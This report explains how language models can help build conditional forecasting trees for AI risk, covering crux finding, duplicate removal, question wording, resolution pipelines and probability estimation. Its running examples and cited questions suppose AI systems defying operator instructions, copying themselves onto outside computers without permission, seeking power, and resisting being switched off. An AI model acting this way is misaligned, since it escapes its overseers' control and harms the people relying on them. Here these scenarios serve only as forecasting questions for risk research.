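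The one demonstration with a stronger forecaster used Claude Opus 5.5, which made 30 forecasts of whether the price of access to the best AI models would halve by the end of 2027. Comparing the forecasts gave 86 distinct cruxes. This shows that the method works with a larger model, but it doesn't show whether that model could have named the cruxes in advance.

In the basketball test, another problem is that each rollout read only one report per team, so two rollouts could differ over a fact simply because only one had read it. One crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game ten days earlier. The reports even gave different records for the team, 27–7 in two and 26–6 in the third. A model given all three reports would have little reason to expect disagreement about the turnovers. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may come from how the reports were written.

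The matching is also hard to verify. The researchers checked the reranker against a language model's judgments on 2,000 pairs of cruxes, and no human judged any of the pairs. The language model found 34 matches, and the reranker's grouping recovered about two-thirds of them. Only three of the 34 linked an advance crux to one from the rollouts. Matches of this kind determine the overlap, and three are too few to show how well the reranker detects them.

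The result had the same direction under every definition of a match and every combination of models the researchers tried. Its size is less certain, because asking the model for a second set of advance cruxes changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points.

### Which kind of crux a tree needs

The test was about cruxes in the narrower sense, the points on which a model's own forecasts disagree. A tree needs cruxes in the broader sense, and a question can be a crux in one sense but not the other.

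If every rollout on the running example treated a shutdown order the same way, comparing them would miss the order, even though learning whether it came would change the forecast considerably. Conversely, the rollouts might disagree about whether an AI accident in 2025 was the operator's fault, but that question cannot be a node if a published investigation has already answered it.

Many of the disagreements in Reber and colleagues' data are of this sort. Anyone can look up how many turnovers Iowa State forced or what an airline's risk score is. Such points are best settled before estimating the probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this automatically. A supervising model reads ten forecasts of the same question, identifies where they differ, such as on how often similar events have happened, and searches the web for the answers.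 It substantially outperformed the two other supervisors the researchers tried.

The mismatch between the advance cruxes and the rollouts' disagreements therefore matters much less for a tree. Reber and colleagues say that the advance cruxes read as sensible questions and that many may bear on the outcome. Their test gave every crux equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the ones the model missed were important. Dai and colleagues measured informativeness directly, but only for cruxes that models named in advance, so it isn't known which method finds more informative cruxes.

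Asking a model for cruxes in advance is still a reasonable way to start a list of nodes. Pooling the cruxes from separate rollouts is a good second source, because it keeps premises that all the forecasts share, which comparing pairs would discard. Comparing pairs is most useful for finding weak points in the evidence. A future event that rollouts disagree about may also make a good node if it is relevant to U, since its outcome is probably uncertain.

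### Getting a wider range of candidates

Giving a model recent news greatly changes the questions it proposes. Bosse and colleagues found that models asked directly for varied topics tended to repeat themselves and often gave topics that were too broad or out of date. So they gave their system 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. A model with web search proposed between one and seven rough questions from each text, 14,073 in total. In earlier trials without search, models wrote plausible but outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026.

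Starting from news articles also narrows the range of subjects. Bosse and colleagues' final questions were mostly about policy, markets, courts and diplomacy, and they note that their approach favors current affairs over science and technology. For an ultimate question about AI in 2040, a builder would probably also want to start from technical papers and notes from expert interviews.

The prompt should also rule out the easiest answer, which is the ultimate question with an earlier deadline. Dai and colleagues told their models not to propose this. In the running example, it would be whether a disaster will cause over 1,000 deaths before 2030. A yes would be informative but would come too late to be a warning.

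The human interviewers usually asked for events that would raise P(U), but a prompt can also ask for events that would lower it. These bring in different subjects, such as whether AI systems reliably accept being switched off in independent tests. Simply changing "a government orders a shutdown" to "no government orders a shutdown" adds nothing, because it is the same crux.

It also guards against a list of only dramatic, improbable events, which was a problem in the human interviews. Only 29.1% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved yes, about the same share as on Metaculus.

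Another option is to tell the model to answer as different kinds of people, or personas. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this on creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a tin can. They chose or generated sets of personas that differed from one another as much as possible. Their most effective method increased the diversity of the answers by 78.8% over prompts without a persona, while 98.5% of the answers remained valid. On a set of open-ended chat prompts, it nearly doubled the spread of answers compared with random personas.

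The gain may not carry over to forecasting, because a crux has to be informative, while an unusual use for a tin can only has to be possible. Varying the starting estimate may be more useful for a tree. In the human studies, people who thought extinction very unlikely had mostly different cruxes from people who feared it. A builder could ask the model for cruxes twice, first as someone who puts the probability of U at 0.1% and then as someone who puts it at 25%.

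Reber and colleagues also used two simpler prompts for basketball. One required at least one crux from each of six categories, including health, coaching and recent form. The other required at least twelve and told the model not to filter them, because a later step would remove the bad ones. They pooled the answers to all their prompts before scoring them, so the results don't show which prompt worked best.

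### How repetitive models are

How much of this effort is necessary depends on how repetitive models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

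Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also produced many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. If cruxes follow the same pattern, a builder can get unusual ones, but only by asking many times or in different ways. The crux that comes up most often also isn't necessarily the most important.

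In studies of other kinds of questions, some models wrote less varied questions than others. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) had models write test questions about documents. Most produced about as much variety as human question writers, but some highly capable models, such as GPT-4.1, produced less. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) examined questions meant to probe the weak points of an argument, and half of those from the Qwen2.5-VL model family followed a few fixed templates.

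Using several models may help less than expected. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) compared the questions that different models wrote for designing knowledge databases and found the most overlap between Gemini and GPT. Dai and colleagues likewise found that different models tend to propose similar cruxes for the same forecasting question.

### Removing duplicates

A few dozen calls can produce hundreds of candidate questions, many of them paraphrases. The usual first step in finding duplicates is to convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings are then compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Bosse and colleagues grouped questions with a similarity of at least 0.85, then had a language model check each group for true duplicates.

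That second check is essential, because questions on the same subject have similar embeddings even when they ask different things. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Small differences matter even more for forecasting questions. In Dai and colleagues' data, 24% of the crux pairs above 0.8 resolved differently. When both cruxes in such a pair included a number, the numbers differed 84% of the time.

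In the running example, "a government orders a deployed AI system shut down" and "a government fines the operator of a deployed AI system" might well score above the cutoff. A fine is much more likely than a shutdown and would be much weaker evidence about the danger. Deleting one of them at random could remove the better crux.

Bosse and colleagues' evidence that their procedure works is weaker than it looks. They drew 15 random pairs of questions from each of 12 topics and found no duplicates. But the largest topic had 337 questions, or more than 56,000 pairs, so a sample of 15 would almost certainly contain no duplicates even if the topic had several dozen. A better check is to pair each question with the one most similar to it and ask whether the same evidence would settle both.

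## Turning candidates into questions that can be resolved

Most candidate cruxes are too vague to resolve. The first draft of the running example's crux, "an AI gets out of control and the authorities step in", leaves it unclear whether a regulator's warning letter would count as stepping in.

Before a phrase like this can be a node, it needs a deadline, and preferably a start date so that an event from last year doesn't count. It also needs a threshold for how serious the event must be, a source the resolver will check, and rules for borderline cases. A good way to find those cases is to imagine how the question could resolve wrongly.

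### Rewriting the running example

The short version of the crux is "by the end of 2028 a government orders a deployed AI system shut down after it acted against its operators' instructions". This works as a title, but the question could still resolve yes or no incorrectly.

A false yes could occur if a government forced a company to withdraw a chatbot because of a trade dispute. Almost every chatbot has ignored an instruction at some point, so the order would come "after" the system acted against instructions. The question would resolve yes, even though the order would be no evidence of whether AI systems are getting out of control. The criteria therefore have to require that the system's behavior be a reason for the order.

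To see how a question could resolve to a false no, suppose a regulator finds that an AI system running a power grid has been overriding its operators, and orders it "suspended" for six months. This is what the forecaster had in mind, but a strict resolver might decide that a suspension is not a shutdown. Bosse and colleagues told their resolver models to read criteria extremely literally, even where a reasonable reader would interpret the question differently.

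A full version could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Period | The government issues the order between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 (UTC) |
| Government | A national government or the European Union, including regulators and courts |
| Deployed | The system was doing real work outside tests |
| Shut down | A binding order stops all use of the system in that jurisdiction for at least 30 days, even if the order calls this a suspension or withdrawal |
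| Reason | The order or an official statement gives the system's actions against its operators' instructions as a reason |
| Source | The published order, or reports by at least two of Reuters, AP and AFP, by 31 January 2029 |
| Borderline cases | An order that a court later overturns counts. A voluntary shutdown or a secret order does not |

Other writers could reasonably choose differently. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a similar question about whether developers would try to disable an AI system that had sought power, for example by copying itself or taking over a bank account. Their version counts both voluntary shutdowns and those a regulator compels. It requires that the system cost at least $5 million to develop, which rules out small experiments.

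The forecaster should set her probabilities only after reading the full version. If the 0.30 referred to the looser phrase, it would be too high for the full version.

### A pipeline that writes and resolves questions

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated the whole process for questions that would resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Most steps used agents, which are models that can search the web and read pages before answering.

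1. **Seed text.** The researchers collected 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.
2. **Rough question.** From these texts an agent wrote the 14,073 drafts, whose general meaning was clear but which nobody could yet resolve.
3. **Refined question.** Another agent turned each draft into a title, a background summary and resolution criteria. It had to define every important term and find a source certain to have the answer by the deadline.
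4. **Checks.** Separate agents rated each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The question had to get the top rating on all three.
5. **Removal of duplicates.** A model compared similar questions and removed those that asked the same thing.
6. **Resolution.** In January 2026, three Gemini 3 Pro agents looked up each answer. If they disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

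The ambiguity check included estimating whether ten people who read the question and its source would agree on the answer. For the resolvability check, the agent had to open the source, if it already existed, and try to read the current figure. A fourth agent forecast each question so that the researchers could remove any with a probability below 2% or above 98%. They found so few of these questions that they kept them.

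Only 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) kept a similarly small share, 7% of the 744,963 questions that a model drafted from news articles containing the answers. A second model rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. In a smaller run with a stronger model that cost about ten times as much, 41% of the articles yielded a usable question, compared with 21% in the main run, although the two runs used different newspapers.

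### How good the questions were

Bosse and colleagues had expert forecasters rate 149 of the questions that survived strict filtering. The experts accepted 75.2% and rejected about a quarter, 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting and 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but the percentage implies 112, and 122 would bring the total to 159.

Another expert resolved 100 random questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three had to be annulled, meaning canceled because nobody could give them a proper answer. The researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% rather than 3% because they started by assuming that every possible rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one annulled question and one sound question to the sample, which gives 4 out of 102.

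Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, FutureSearch's summary of the work. Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system does better, but the evidence is thin because the 95% interval around their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate, and the experts judged 8.1% of the questions too flawed to resolve. It is safer to conclude that models can roughly match a good platform at writing clean short-term questions, provided that someone discards most of the drafts.

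The automatic resolver made four errors on the same 100 questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). It got one yes and one no wrong, and it answered two questions that it should have annulled. For comparison, always answering no would have been right about 70% of the time.

The missed annulments are the more worrying errors. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, but the resolver annulled only five. All five came from the Opus tiebreaker, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. In a tree, a false "no" changes the forecast just as a real one does. If nobody could find out whether a shutdown order had been issued and the resolver answered "no", the forecaster would lower P(U) from 13.1% to 8% without good reason. Resolvers should be able to answer "cannot tell", which leaves the forecast unchanged.

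Accuracy also depends on the question's subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a single-model resolver from Chainlink Labs that was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. Cruxes about AI policy are more like the politics questions than the sports questions.

Checking the wording in advance will not catch every problem. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputes on Polymarket, a prediction market, and found that models were poor at predicting which questions people would dispute, but reliable at judging the disputes afterward.

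### Where the questions failed

One common type of question, whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, was clear but almost useless. Bosse and colleagues found that the answer was nearly always no, because governments and bodies like the EU move slowly. A model that reads about a planned AI law will readily propose its adoption by the end of the quarter as a crux, but the question would be more informative with a later deadline.

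Another problem is proving that something did not happen. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. But one of the pipeline's questions was whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, and a lack of reports is poor evidence that it didn't. The Gemini agents got this question wrong because they relied on search results when they needed to check the list itself. The running example has the same weakness, since a small country's regulator could order a shutdown without any news agency noticing. Limiting the question to a few large jurisdictions would make a no easier to verify, but it would miss orders elsewhere.

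Sources also fail to publish the necessary figure, which caused all three annulments in the hand-checked sample. Two questions named sources that did not publish the required data, and for the third, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Even when the data exist, agents struggle with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDFs.

Web pages can also change before anyone checks them. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grants on its website during a fixed period. Gemini answered using the current page, which had an update date within the period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page. Saving a copy of the source on the deadline would avoid this problem.

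### What a question can lose when it becomes precise

Bosse and colleagues wanted questions for testing forecasters, so they told the refining agent to put the quality of the question ahead of faithfulness to the draft. The agent was supposed to move numerical thresholds to where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally so that a reasonable forecast would fall between 30% and 70%. It could also replace a vague event with a narrower one that was easier to check. Their example replaces a war between China and Taiwan with either side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours.

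These instructions are risky for a tree, where an uncertain question is useful only if its answer also bears on U. The audit shows that models can write resolvable questions, but it did not measure whether the refined questions kept what made the drafts informative.

Human writers also lose the point, even when they try to keep it. One of McCaslin and colleagues' experts imagined a major AI disaster that led the United States, China and other countries to cooperate closely on AI alignment. The finished question asks whether, by 2050, there will be an international body for AI standards that has at least $20 million a year, includes the United States and China, and is led by people who understand the risk. The question leaves out the disaster, so a yes could now come from decades of peaceful diplomacy, which might mean something quite different for the chance of extinction.

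Thresholds can also make a question uninformative. Suppose the builder of the running example excludes minor cases by requiring that the system had at least 100 million users. The chance of a yes might fall from 30% to 1%. Even if a yes would raise P(U) to 40%, the answer would be no 99% of the time, and a no would only lower the forecast from 13.1% to 12.8%. Loosening the question too far has a similar effect. If the question resolved yes whenever any public body asked any operator to pause an AI system, a yes might be 98% likely and raise the forecast only to 13.2%.

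McCaslin and colleagues' question writers changed thresholds for this reason. An expert had suggested asking whether AI systems would autonomously buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year, which was probably close to certain by 2030. The final question resolves yes if, for example, an executive at a company with at least $500 million in revenue reports that AI handles 40% of its purchasing.

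A simple safeguard is to estimate P(U|c) for both the rough idea and the finished question. If a yes to the finished question would move the forecast much less than a yes to the rough idea, the rewrite has probably lost something important.

### Questions for 2030 to 2070

The evidence on automatic question writing comes from questions that resolved within about three months. Many cruxes in a tree about AI risk take years or decades to resolve, and questions about them are harder to write.

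The writer of a three-month question can look up today's figure and set the threshold near it. For a 2050 question, plausible values may differ by a factor of a thousand, so almost any threshold could turn out extreme. The source may also be gone by then. If a publication had a 3% chance each year of closing or changing its methods, it would have slightly less than a 50% chance of lasting unchanged from 2026 to 2050.

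The question writers in McCaslin and colleagues' study often relied on AI benchmarks, named people and expert panels. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. The study's definition of highly capable AI for 2070 includes an average score of 90% on a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Leading models have since passed 90%, so this condition no longer excludes much. People and organizations may also not last until a question resolves. One question for 2030 depends on a survey of six research groups, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, before the study came out.

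A panel can adapt to changes that the writer did not foresee, but part of the question stays vague until the panel meets. The million-deaths crux requires experts to judge whether the world's response reduced the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. Two competent panels could easily disagree about that. The writers could not turn some ideas into questions, and at least a dozen of the experts' suggestions, including one about the economy "getting crazy", have no finished wording in the published list.

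Mistakes in long-range questions also take much longer to discover. Bosse and colleagues could audit their questions after three months, while a flaw in a question about 2050 may not show until 2050. The annulment rate for long-range nodes is therefore probably higher than their 3.9%. A writer can reduce the risk by naming a backup source and saying who will resolve the question if both sources fail.

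The ultimate question needs the same care. In the running example, "an AI system causes a disaster with over 1,000 deaths" leaves unclear whether to count an attack by terrorists who planned it with a chatbot. For a question about repeated harm from companies' AI systems, McCaslin and colleagues had a panel decide whether the damage would have happened without the AI. Under that rule, the attack would count if the terrorists could not have managed it without the chatbot. The forecaster needs to know the rule before she gives either estimate, 25% or 8%, because a shutdown order is much weaker evidence about terrorists than about AI systems that disobey their operators.

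## Arranging the nodes and estimating the probabilities between them

Once the questions are precisely worded, the builder orders them, usually by deadline, and gets a probability for every branch. A second crux in the running example shows which probabilities the builder needs.

The second crux, d, is "by the end of 2030 an AI system copies itself onto outside computers without permission". The forecaster gives d a 50% chance if a shutdown order has been issued and 20% if not, because an order would suggest that companies are struggling to control their systems. She then estimates P(U) for each combination of answers.

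| Shutdown order (c) | Copying (d) | Probability of the combination | P(U) given the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.20 |
| No | No | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.05 |

The earlier numbers still hold. P(U) averages 25% after an order, 8% without one and 13.1% overall.

The tree now has seven probabilities: one for c, two for d and four for U. With n yes/no cruxes, there are 2^n combinations of answers, each with its own conditional probability of U. The cruxes need another 2^n − 1 probabilities, for a total of 2^(n+1) − 1. A ten-crux tree therefore has 2,047. A model could estimate them all, but nobody could check them, and many would concern combinations so specific that there is little evidence about them.

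### Trees that need fewer numbers

Builders can shrink the count by making assumptions about how the cruxes relate to each other and to U.

| Arrangement | Numbers for 4 cruxes | Numbers for 10 cruxes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 31 | 2,047 | Nothing |
| Independent cruxes | 20 | 1,034 | The tendency of warnings to come together |
| Naive Bayes | 9 | 21 | Overlap in what the cruxes reveal about U |
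| Two hidden variables | 13 | 25 | Direct links between cruxes and U |
| Every step necessary | 4 | 10 | Other routes to U |

Treating the cruxes as independent means giving each one a single probability, whatever happened to the others. In the running example, d would get its overall probability of 29% on both branches. P(U) falls only from 13.1% to 12.8%, but the chance of both warnings occurring falls from 15% to 8.7%. This also saves few estimates, because every combination of outcomes still needs its own P(U).

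Naive Bayes avoids that by reversing the conditional questions. The forecaster gives P(U), then estimates how likely each crux is in futures with the disaster and in futures without it. The method assumes that the cruxes are independent within each group, so the forecaster can multiply the starting odds by one ratio for each crux. In the running example, a shutdown order is 2.2 times as likely in futures with the disaster as in those without, and copying is 2.5 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives a P(U) of 46% if both events happen, compared with 35% in the full tree. The method counts some evidence twice because both events partly reflect how hard AI systems are to control.

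*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden variables to reduce this double counting. A hidden variable is an unobserved condition that explains why several cruxes tend to be true together, such as whether AI systems are hard to control. Suppose this condition has a 50% chance of holding, and two cruxes each have an 80% chance if it holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each crux then has a 50% chance overall, and the chance of both is 34%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

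Nobody can resolve a hidden variable, and people may disagree about which ones exist. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a hypothetical Arjun, who thinks a government's handling of two different crises depends on its general institutional competence, and Bernice, who judges each crisis separately. Bernice may therefore need both of two questions that Arjun considers nearly redundant.

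When an outcome requires every step to succeed, another shortcut is to estimate only the path on which they all do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an AI-risk organization, and elsewhere modeled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack this way. They asked for the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the right probability for the whole attack only if the steps before the previous one add no further information. To save time, they also didn't ask experts how AI would change steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The shortcut doesn't fit the running example, because 56 of its 131 disasters per 1,000 futures happen without a shutdown order.

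A builder can also ask only about the most likely paths and assume that no disasters occur on the others. The resulting P(U) is too low by at most the combined probability of the skipped paths. Skipping 2% of futures is tolerable when P(U) is 13.1%, but it could miss nearly all of the risk when P(U) is 0.1%. Less likely paths can also account for much of the risk. In the running example, the futures in which both warnings occur make up only 15% of the total but contain 40% of the disasters.

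### How to ask for the numbers

If a builder asks for P(U|c) and P(U|not-c) in separate calls, neither answer can influence the other. But the two calls may find different evidence, so part of the gap between the answers may be noise. This matters little when the gap is 17 points, but a great deal when it is one point. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the guide to a commercial tool, describes forecasting both branches together for this reason, but gives no accuracy figures. In a single conversation, however, the first answer can anchor the second. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which simulates expert panels with language models, describes the choice as a trade-off between consistency and independence.

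There seems to be no published comparison of the two approaches for pairs of branches. The closest evidence is in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025), which compared asking for each possible answer's probability in its own call with asking for all of them at once. Separate calls did better for seven of eight models. For a yes/no question, using separate calls means asking for the chance of yes and the chance of no, then scaling the two to add up to 100%. Answers of 30% and 90% would become 25% and 75%.

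A builder can also get P(U|c) indirectly, through Bayes' rule:

P(U|c) = P(c|U) × P(U) / P(c)

The forecaster imagines a 2040 in which the disaster has happened and estimates the probability that a shutdown order came first. An answer of 57% gives P(U|c) = 0.57 × 0.131 / 0.30, or about 25%. This method is most useful when there are past disasters to count. Without them, it replaces one hard question with another and adds the errors in P(U) and P(c).

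Qiu and colleagues ask the model for P(U|c), then use the answer as P(c|U) and one minus the answer as P(c|not-U). They show that this shortcut is correct if U starts at 50% and the evidence is symmetric, which is a natural assumption for their task of choosing between two competing outcomes. It would be dangerous in a tree about rare events. In the running example, a P(U|c) of 25% would count as evidence against the disaster because it is below 50%, even though it is nearly double the starting estimate of 13.1%. Copying, which raises P(U) to 28% on its own, would also count against the disaster. Together, the two warnings would give a P(U) of 11%, while the full tree gives 35%. Comparing each answer with the real starting estimate avoids this problem.

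Averaging several answers helps only if they differ in useful ways. Nafar and colleagues tried up to five answers per question and found no meaningful improvement, but they had set the models to vary their answers very little. Lorenz and Fritz gave copies of a model different personas, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas read a summary of each other's arguments, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. A panel that runs on one model can therefore agree closely and still be wrong, so using several models is better.

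The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose one forecaster puts P(c) at 10% and P(U|c) at 5%, while another puts them at 50% and 45%. The averages are the running example's 30% and 25%, which give a 7.5% chance of an order followed by a disaster. But multiplying each forecaster's own numbers first gives 0.5% and 22.5%, which average 11.5%. Averaging node by node ignores that the forecaster who thinks an order is more likely also expects more danger after it. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the numbers for each run of their simulation from a single expert.

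Very small probabilities need extra care, because 0.1% and 0.01% look similar but differ by a factor of ten. A model that rounds to whole percentages can't express either. Asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, would avoid the rounding, but there seems to be no published test of whether it makes models more accurate. Minimum values can also distort small probabilities. Qiu and colleagues adjust their probabilities so that none is exactly 0 or 1, which stops a single extreme answer from overriding all the others. However, a floor of 1% would make a P(U) of 0.1% ten times too high.

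The model may answer a different question from the one the builder meant. Lorenz and Fritz asked simulated experts about the size of ransom payments. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, about $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. In the running example, the same mistake would give 7.5%, the chance of both an order and a disaster, instead of the conditional probability of 25%.

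### Supposing that c happened and making it happen

Statisticians distinguish P(U|c) from P(U|do(c)), the probability of U if someone made c happen. The two can point in opposite directions.

Suppose AI systems turn out to be hard to control in 300 of the running example's 1,000 futures and easy to control in the other 700.

| | Futures | With a shutdown order | Chance of disaster with an order | Chance of disaster without one |
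|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 300 | 240 | 30% | 40% |
| Easy to control | 700 | 60 | 5% | 5% |

These figures reproduce the forecaster's 25% and 8%. But the order itself never makes a disaster more likely, and it makes one less likely when systems are hard to control. If someone could force an order in every future, 12.5% of futures would contain a disaster, compared with 15.5% if someone could block every order. Seeing an order still raises the probability of disaster because orders mostly come in the dangerous futures.

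Decisions often reveal something about the people who make them. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* imagines a market on the risk of nuclear war if Donald Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other, but also what the decision revealed about Trump's state of mind and what else he might do. So the price would not show the effect of the no-fly zone alone. The essay notes that the economist Robin Hanson made a related point in 2013 about decision-makers who know things that traders don't.

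A model can mistake either kind of question for the other. If it treats the 25% as the effect of an order, it will advise a minister against a measure that would reduce the risk. If it treats "if a government orders a shutdown" as a question about effects when filling in the tree, it will answer 12.5% and 15.5% instead of 25% and 8%. An order would then appear to be slight evidence against U, and P(U) would come out at 14.6%.

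In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) produced the first kind of error in small language models trained on artificial worlds where correlation and causal effect had opposite signs. When their prompts contained only observational data, the models got the direction of the effect backward in 29 of 50 worlds. Training on more examples of interventions made their predicted effects larger but did not correct the direction. When the prompts contained only interventional data, the models were right in 41 of 50 worlds. The largest model had under a billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how often today's leading models make this mistake.

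Leading models also have trouble reasoning from an assumed condition. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 220 open-ended what-if questions, and the best scored 64.62%. A recurring fault was "premise drift", in which an answer moves away from the assumed condition. The benchmark grades causal explanations rather than probabilities, but the same drift in a tree would probably pull a model's estimate of P(U|c) toward P(U).

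Clear wording should help a model distinguish learning that an order was issued from choosing to issue it. For the tree, the prompt could be "Suppose you learn in January 2029 that a government issued this order. How likely is the disaster?" For a minister's decision, it could be "Suppose this government issues the order because of your advice, and nothing else about the AI systems is different." FutureSearch likewise has a separate tool for conditions the user controls.

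### How well models fill in an existing network

Nafar and colleagues ran the broadest test of models' conditional probabilities. They took 80 published Bayesian networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance, and gave eight models the nodes, the arrows and a short description of each node. They then compared the probabilities the models supplied with the published ones.

The five ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than a baseline that gave every possible answer the same probability. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their ordinary counterparts. When the researchers scrambled the variable names, so that a question might be about construction time given lung cancer, the models did only slightly better than random numbers, so they were using the variables' meanings. The models' estimates beat the baselines even for nodes that depended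 on as many as five others.

When the researchers used the model's internal probability for the word "true" as the estimate, the results were worse than picking numbers at random, so a builder should ask the model to state a number instead.

However, an estimate can beat equal probabilities and still be far from the published figure. The researchers measured error with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the estimate moves away from the published figure. If the published figure is 8%, the equal-probability estimate of 50% scores 0.60 and an estimate of 30% scores 0.21. The 30% estimate scores much better, but it is almost four times the published figure.

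The collection includes networks whose probabilities came from data, from experts or from both, so the published figures are not always facts about the world. It is also public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Many of the networks cover well-studied subjects, whereas nobody has data on how often AI disasters follow shutdown orders.

The errors also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best where the published probabilities were close to certain and worst where they were not, which suggests overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

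Adding even a few real observations improved the estimates considerably. The researchers combined the model's probability, q, with the data like this:

p = (αq + number of yes cases) / (α + total number of cases)

Here α is the number of imaginary cases that the model's estimate counts as. The researchers made it very small, so the model's estimate mattered most where there were no data. A tree about AI disasters would have no data for any estimate of P(U|c), so p would equal q.

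### Having a model build the network too

Nafar and colleagues supplied the arrangement of the nodes, but in ANCHOR a model creates the arrangement as well. For an everyday scenario with two possible outcomes, a model writes sentences for and against each outcome, extracts factors from them and sorts the factors into groups. When the system gets a new detail about the scenario, it selects the relevant factors. It then calculates one probability with naive Bayes and another with hidden variables, and takes a weighted average of the two.

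Qiu and colleagues tested this on pairs of details that both favored the same outcome. The system had to agree with people about which detail favored that outcome more, or whether the two were equal. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR scored 60.6%, while simply asking the same model for probabilities scored 47.0%. An earlier system that used only naive Bayes scored 52.6%, and random guessing scores 33.3%.

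The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. In that comparison, the full version scored 59.6%, compared with 50.6% without hidden variables and 55.7% without naive Bayes. With a smaller model, removing naive Bayes lowered the score more than removing the hidden variables, so neither method was clearly better. Replacing the model's probabilities with cruder estimates, which started each factor at 25%, 50% or 75%, reduced the score to 48.3%. Adding many factors without grouping them reduced it most, to 40.0%, so a builder who adds dozens of cruxes without working out how they overlap may make the tree worse.

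This test measures whether the system ranks evidence in the same order as people. A tree also needs roughly accurate probabilities, and a system can rank two warnings correctly while estimating both at ten times their true probability.

### Simulated expert panels in AI-risk models

Murray and colleagues come closest to filling in a whole AI-risk model with simulated experts. They compared nine human security experts with five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both groups estimated how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small company, assuming the attackers had an AI that could solve a particular cybersecurity task. Murray and colleagues simulated experts partly because this risk model alone required 50 estimates from each person in each round.

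The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Errors in probabilities also compound, so if four probabilities along a path are each 15% too low, the path's probability is 48% too low.

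Lorenz and Fritz reran the same ransomware study with other models. Fritz also co-wrote the original, so the two projects are not fully independent. Their panels of simulated experts again matched the human probabilities well and differed more on quantities. But Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher figures than the humans for the most capable AI systems, so simulated experts evidently don't always err on the low side.

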